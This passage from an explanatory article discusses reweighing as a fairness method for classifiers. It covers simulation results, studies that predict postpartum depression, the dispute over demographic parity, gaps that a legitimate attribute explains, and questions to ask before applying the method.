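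When the minority has the lower base rate, the transfer goes the other way. The minority's miss rate fell by 11.2 points, and most of the improvement in parity came from finding more of its cases. A developer who wants to help a small group with a low base rate may welcome this result, but the model misses about as many additional cases in the majority as it newly finds in the minority.

The pattern was similar for all six classifiers. The decision tree gave the most worrying result when the minority had the higher base rate. The two groups' miss rates differed by 0.3 points without weights and by 4.3 points with reweighing, to the minority's disadvantage. A developer who reweighed the data without first comparing the miss rates would not have known that there was almost no gap to correct.

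Ionescu and colleagues list several limits. They tested one attribute with two groups, a few base rates and a single threshold. They did not use real patients, include label errors, combine sensitive attributes or compare reweighing with other methods. Every model used group membership as an input, whereas hospitals often leave race out of theirs. The size of the harm could therefore be quite different in a real hospital. The researchers also say their results are not an argument against fairness methods in general.

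### Predicting postpartum depression

Research on depression after childbirth shows how much the effect of reweighing depends on the label. In 2021, Yoonyoung Park and colleagues tested the method on models that predicted this depression, using records of patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*. Reweighing raised the ratio of Black women's positive prediction rate to white women's from 0.31 to 0.79. Black women's true positive rate went from 19 percentage points below white women's to 2 points above. When the models predicted the use of mental health services instead, the ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.85 and the difference in true positive rates shrank from 11 points to 2.

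These results appear to favor the method. Park's group also found that Black women were in worse health than white women with the same predicted risk, which suggests that the original model underestimated their needs. But true positive rates based on medical records cover only the cases the health system noticed. If Black women with depression are less likely to get a diagnosis, a model can find the same share of recorded cases in both groups and still miss many more Black women who are ill.

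Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*. They used data on 19,430 patients at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital that routinely screens women after they give birth. About 56% of the patients were non-Hispanic white, 12% Asian American or Pacific Islander, 10% Hispanic white and 7% Black. The label was the result of a questionnaire, not a doctor's diagnosis. With this label, minority patients had the higher base rate. Their odds of a positive result were 1.47 times those of non-Hispanic white patients on one questionnaire and 1.38 times on the other.

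Reweighing therefore gave more weight to the white patients' positive results. On average, the models had predicted a positive result 23.8 points more often for minority patients, and reweighing cut this gap to 2.2 points. Minority patients' miss rate went from 18.4 points lower than white patients' to 1.8 points higher. Wong and colleagues warn that this may bring back a bias against minority patients, whose depression doctors already overlook too often.

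The original gap was probably partly exaggerated, however. Odds 1.47 times as high correspond to a difference in base rates of at most about 10 points, so a gap of 23.8 points is much larger than the groups' questionnaire results justify. (The two figures average the minority groups differently, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.) The unweighted models also predicted poorly. Given one patient with a positive result and one with a negative result, they assigned the higher risk to the positive patient only 61 to 64% of the time, compared with 96% for logistic regression in Ionescu's simulations. When a model separates patients poorly, many have similar scores, so a small shift can move a large number across the threshold.

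The questionnaires are also biased. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses, so the true difference between the groups could be larger than the recorded one.

In *Preparing for the bedside* (2024), Liu, Joly and colleagues had to choose a model for actual use at an urban academic medical centre. The labels for postpartum depression came from diagnosis codes and doctors' notes. In the hospital's 2019 data, about 14% of white patients and 7% of other patients had a recorded case. In a wider network of hospitals, the two rates were almost identical. The table compares some of the models on the 2019 data at a threshold of 30%. Precision is the share of patients with a positive prediction who had a recorded case.

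| Model | Recorded cases found (%) | Precision (%) | Positive predictions, non-white rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 95 | 48 | 0.40 |
| Retrained without race | 94 | 70 | 0.49 |
| Reweighing | 66 | 75 | 0.49 |
| Reweighing with a published rate | 71 | 71 | 0.50 |

The reweighed model missed about a third of the recorded cases, and its ratio was no better than that of the model retrained without race. The size of this drop is surprising because the standard weights keep the total weight of each label the same, so other differences in training may have contributed. The researchers also tried weights based on a published rate of one case in seven births, because they suspected that the hospital's own figure reflected who received treatment. This is a sensible way to use outside evidence, but a single rate for everyone cannot show how many cases doctors missed in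 each group.

The hospital chose the model retrained without race. A positive prediction leads to patient education, a social work referral or lifestyle advice, so missing a case seemed worse than a false alarm. Reviewers also doubted that doctors would know what to do if the software listed race as a main reason for a prediction. Liu and colleagues concede that if doctors underdiagnose non-white patients, the chosen model could perpetuate the disparity.

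For this illness, the same method can raise minority patients' predicted risk when the label is a diagnosis and lower it when the label is a questionnaire result. Whether a lower predicted risk is good for the patient depends on the prediction's consequences. A woman whose illness the model misses may not get help. But in the COMPAS data, a positive prediction of reoffending can harm a defendant, so making such predictions rarer for a group benefits its members, including those who will reoffend. A developer should describe these consequences before deciding which label to call favourable.

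### The dispute over demographic parity

Critics object to demographic parity even when a method achieves it. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* that equal selection rates can hide unfair treatment. An employer could choose the most qualified men and pick the same share of women carelessly. The women would then do worse in the job, and the employer could cite their results to justify hiring fewer women. Dwork's group proposed that a classifier treat similar individuals similarly, which requires agreement on who counts as similar.

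Hardt, Price and Srebro added in 2016 that demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier when the base rates differ. For example, breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a test that gave both sexes a positive result equally often would make no sense. Ionescu and colleagues point out that a developer who uses reweighing to equalise error rates may not realise that it pushes the model towards demographic parity.

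Both objections are strong when the labels are accurate. Parity's defence is that the alternatives also rely on the labels, and can mislead when the labels are wrong. The firm's reweighed classifier selects everyone with strong references. Judged by the managers' labels, it has a true positive rate of 80% for both sexes, but a false positive rate of 20% for men and 40% for women. It therefore appears to violate equalized odds by selecting too many women. But if the managers overlooked half of the suitable women, the real false positive rate is 20% for both sexes, and a developer who removed the apparent difference would make the classifier worse. Blum and Stangl likewise find that requiring equalized odds fails when the labels are wrong.

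Parity can be checked without labels, but it is not neutral. A developer who justifies it as a way to correct biased labels assumes that the groups' true base rates are about equal, and that assumption needs evidence. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the true rates are equal, and the answer can differ between datasets. The exception is where the law requires equal treatment despite a real difference, as with car insurance premiums for men and women.

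### Differences that another attribute explains

A gap can also be partly justified, and Kamiran and Calders admit in their 2012 article that demanding a gap of zero is often too strict. Their example is a car insurer that refuses drivers with several past accidents. If more men than women have had several accidents, the insurer will refuse more men, but Kamiran and Calders consider this acceptable because the accident record explains the difference. Similarly, years of driving experience could explain a difference between age groups.

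Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) developed this into a distinction between differences that a legitimate attribute explains and those it does not. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for car insurance. The insurer refuses all applicants with two or more accidents (40 men and 20 women). Of the rest, it accepts 42 of 60 men (70%) and 72 of 80 women (90%). Overall, it accepts 42% of the men and 72% of the women, a gap of 30 percentage points.

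The explained part is the difference that would remain if the insurer treated men and women with the same accident record alike. If it accepted 80% of both men and women with fewer than two accidents, which is the average of their two rates, it would accept 48% of all men and 64% of all women, an explained difference of 16 points. The other 14 points are unexplained because they come from treating men and women with similar records differently.

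Ordinary reweighing is designed to remove all 30 points from the training data. A developer can remove only the unexplained part by applying the formula separately to each level of the explanatory attribute. Among applicants with fewer than two accidents, the insurer accepted 114 of 140, or about 81%. The weights bring both sexes in this category to that rate, and the records of people with two or more accidents keep a weight of 1 because the insurer refused them all. The weighted acceptance rate is then about 49% for men and 65% for women. The remaining gap of about 16 points matches the explained difference.

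This approach makes cells smaller, since each level of the explanatory attribute needs its own set. It also requires a judgement about which attributes are legitimate, and that judgement can determine the whole result. For example, job type accounts for the whole gap among the ten job applicants, but if employers discouraged women from applying for board jobs, job type itself reflects discrimination and is not a legitimate explanation. The same question applies to working hours in the Census Income data. Accident records seem safer because they relate directly to what the insurer predicts, though they too could be biased if some drivers' accidents are more likely to be recorded.

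### Questions to ask before using reweighing

Before computing any weights, a developer should be able to answer these questions:

- What exactly does the label record, and did both groups have the same chance of receiving it? A diagnosis, for example, depends on seeing a doctor.
- What evidence from outside the training data suggests that the true base rates are equal, or that one group gets too many favourable labels and the other too few?
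- Who gains and who loses from a positive prediction, and is a missed case worse than a false alarm?
- Which group has the higher base rate, and how small is it? The formula will lower that group's predictions, and a small group will feel it most.
- Does a legitimate attribute explain part of the gap, and who decided that it is legitimate?

Ionescu and colleagues suggest that reweighing is suitable when the groups should have equal rates and there is evidence that one group receives too many positive predictions and the other too few. This describes the firm whose managers overlooked suitable women, but not a hospital whose records are accurate and where illness rates really differ between the groups.

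If the labels are reliable and the aim is to miss the same share of cases in each group, setting a separate threshold for each group is more direct than reweighing, where the law allows it. If the aim is to give one group more help without taking any from another, the standard weights are unsuitable because they keep the overall rate fixed. A hospital with this aim could instead lower the threshold for everyone and accept more false alarms.

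If the bias affects particular people within a group, such as women who took parental leave, correcting their labels or collecting new ones is better than reweighing. The same is true if the base rates are equal but there is good evidence of discrimination, since the formula then gives every record a weight of 1. If nobody knows whether a difference is real, the developer could have an independent assessor relabel a random sample from each group. Even a few hundred records per group could reveal a large difference in labelling errors, and the new labels would also make a better test set than the original ones.
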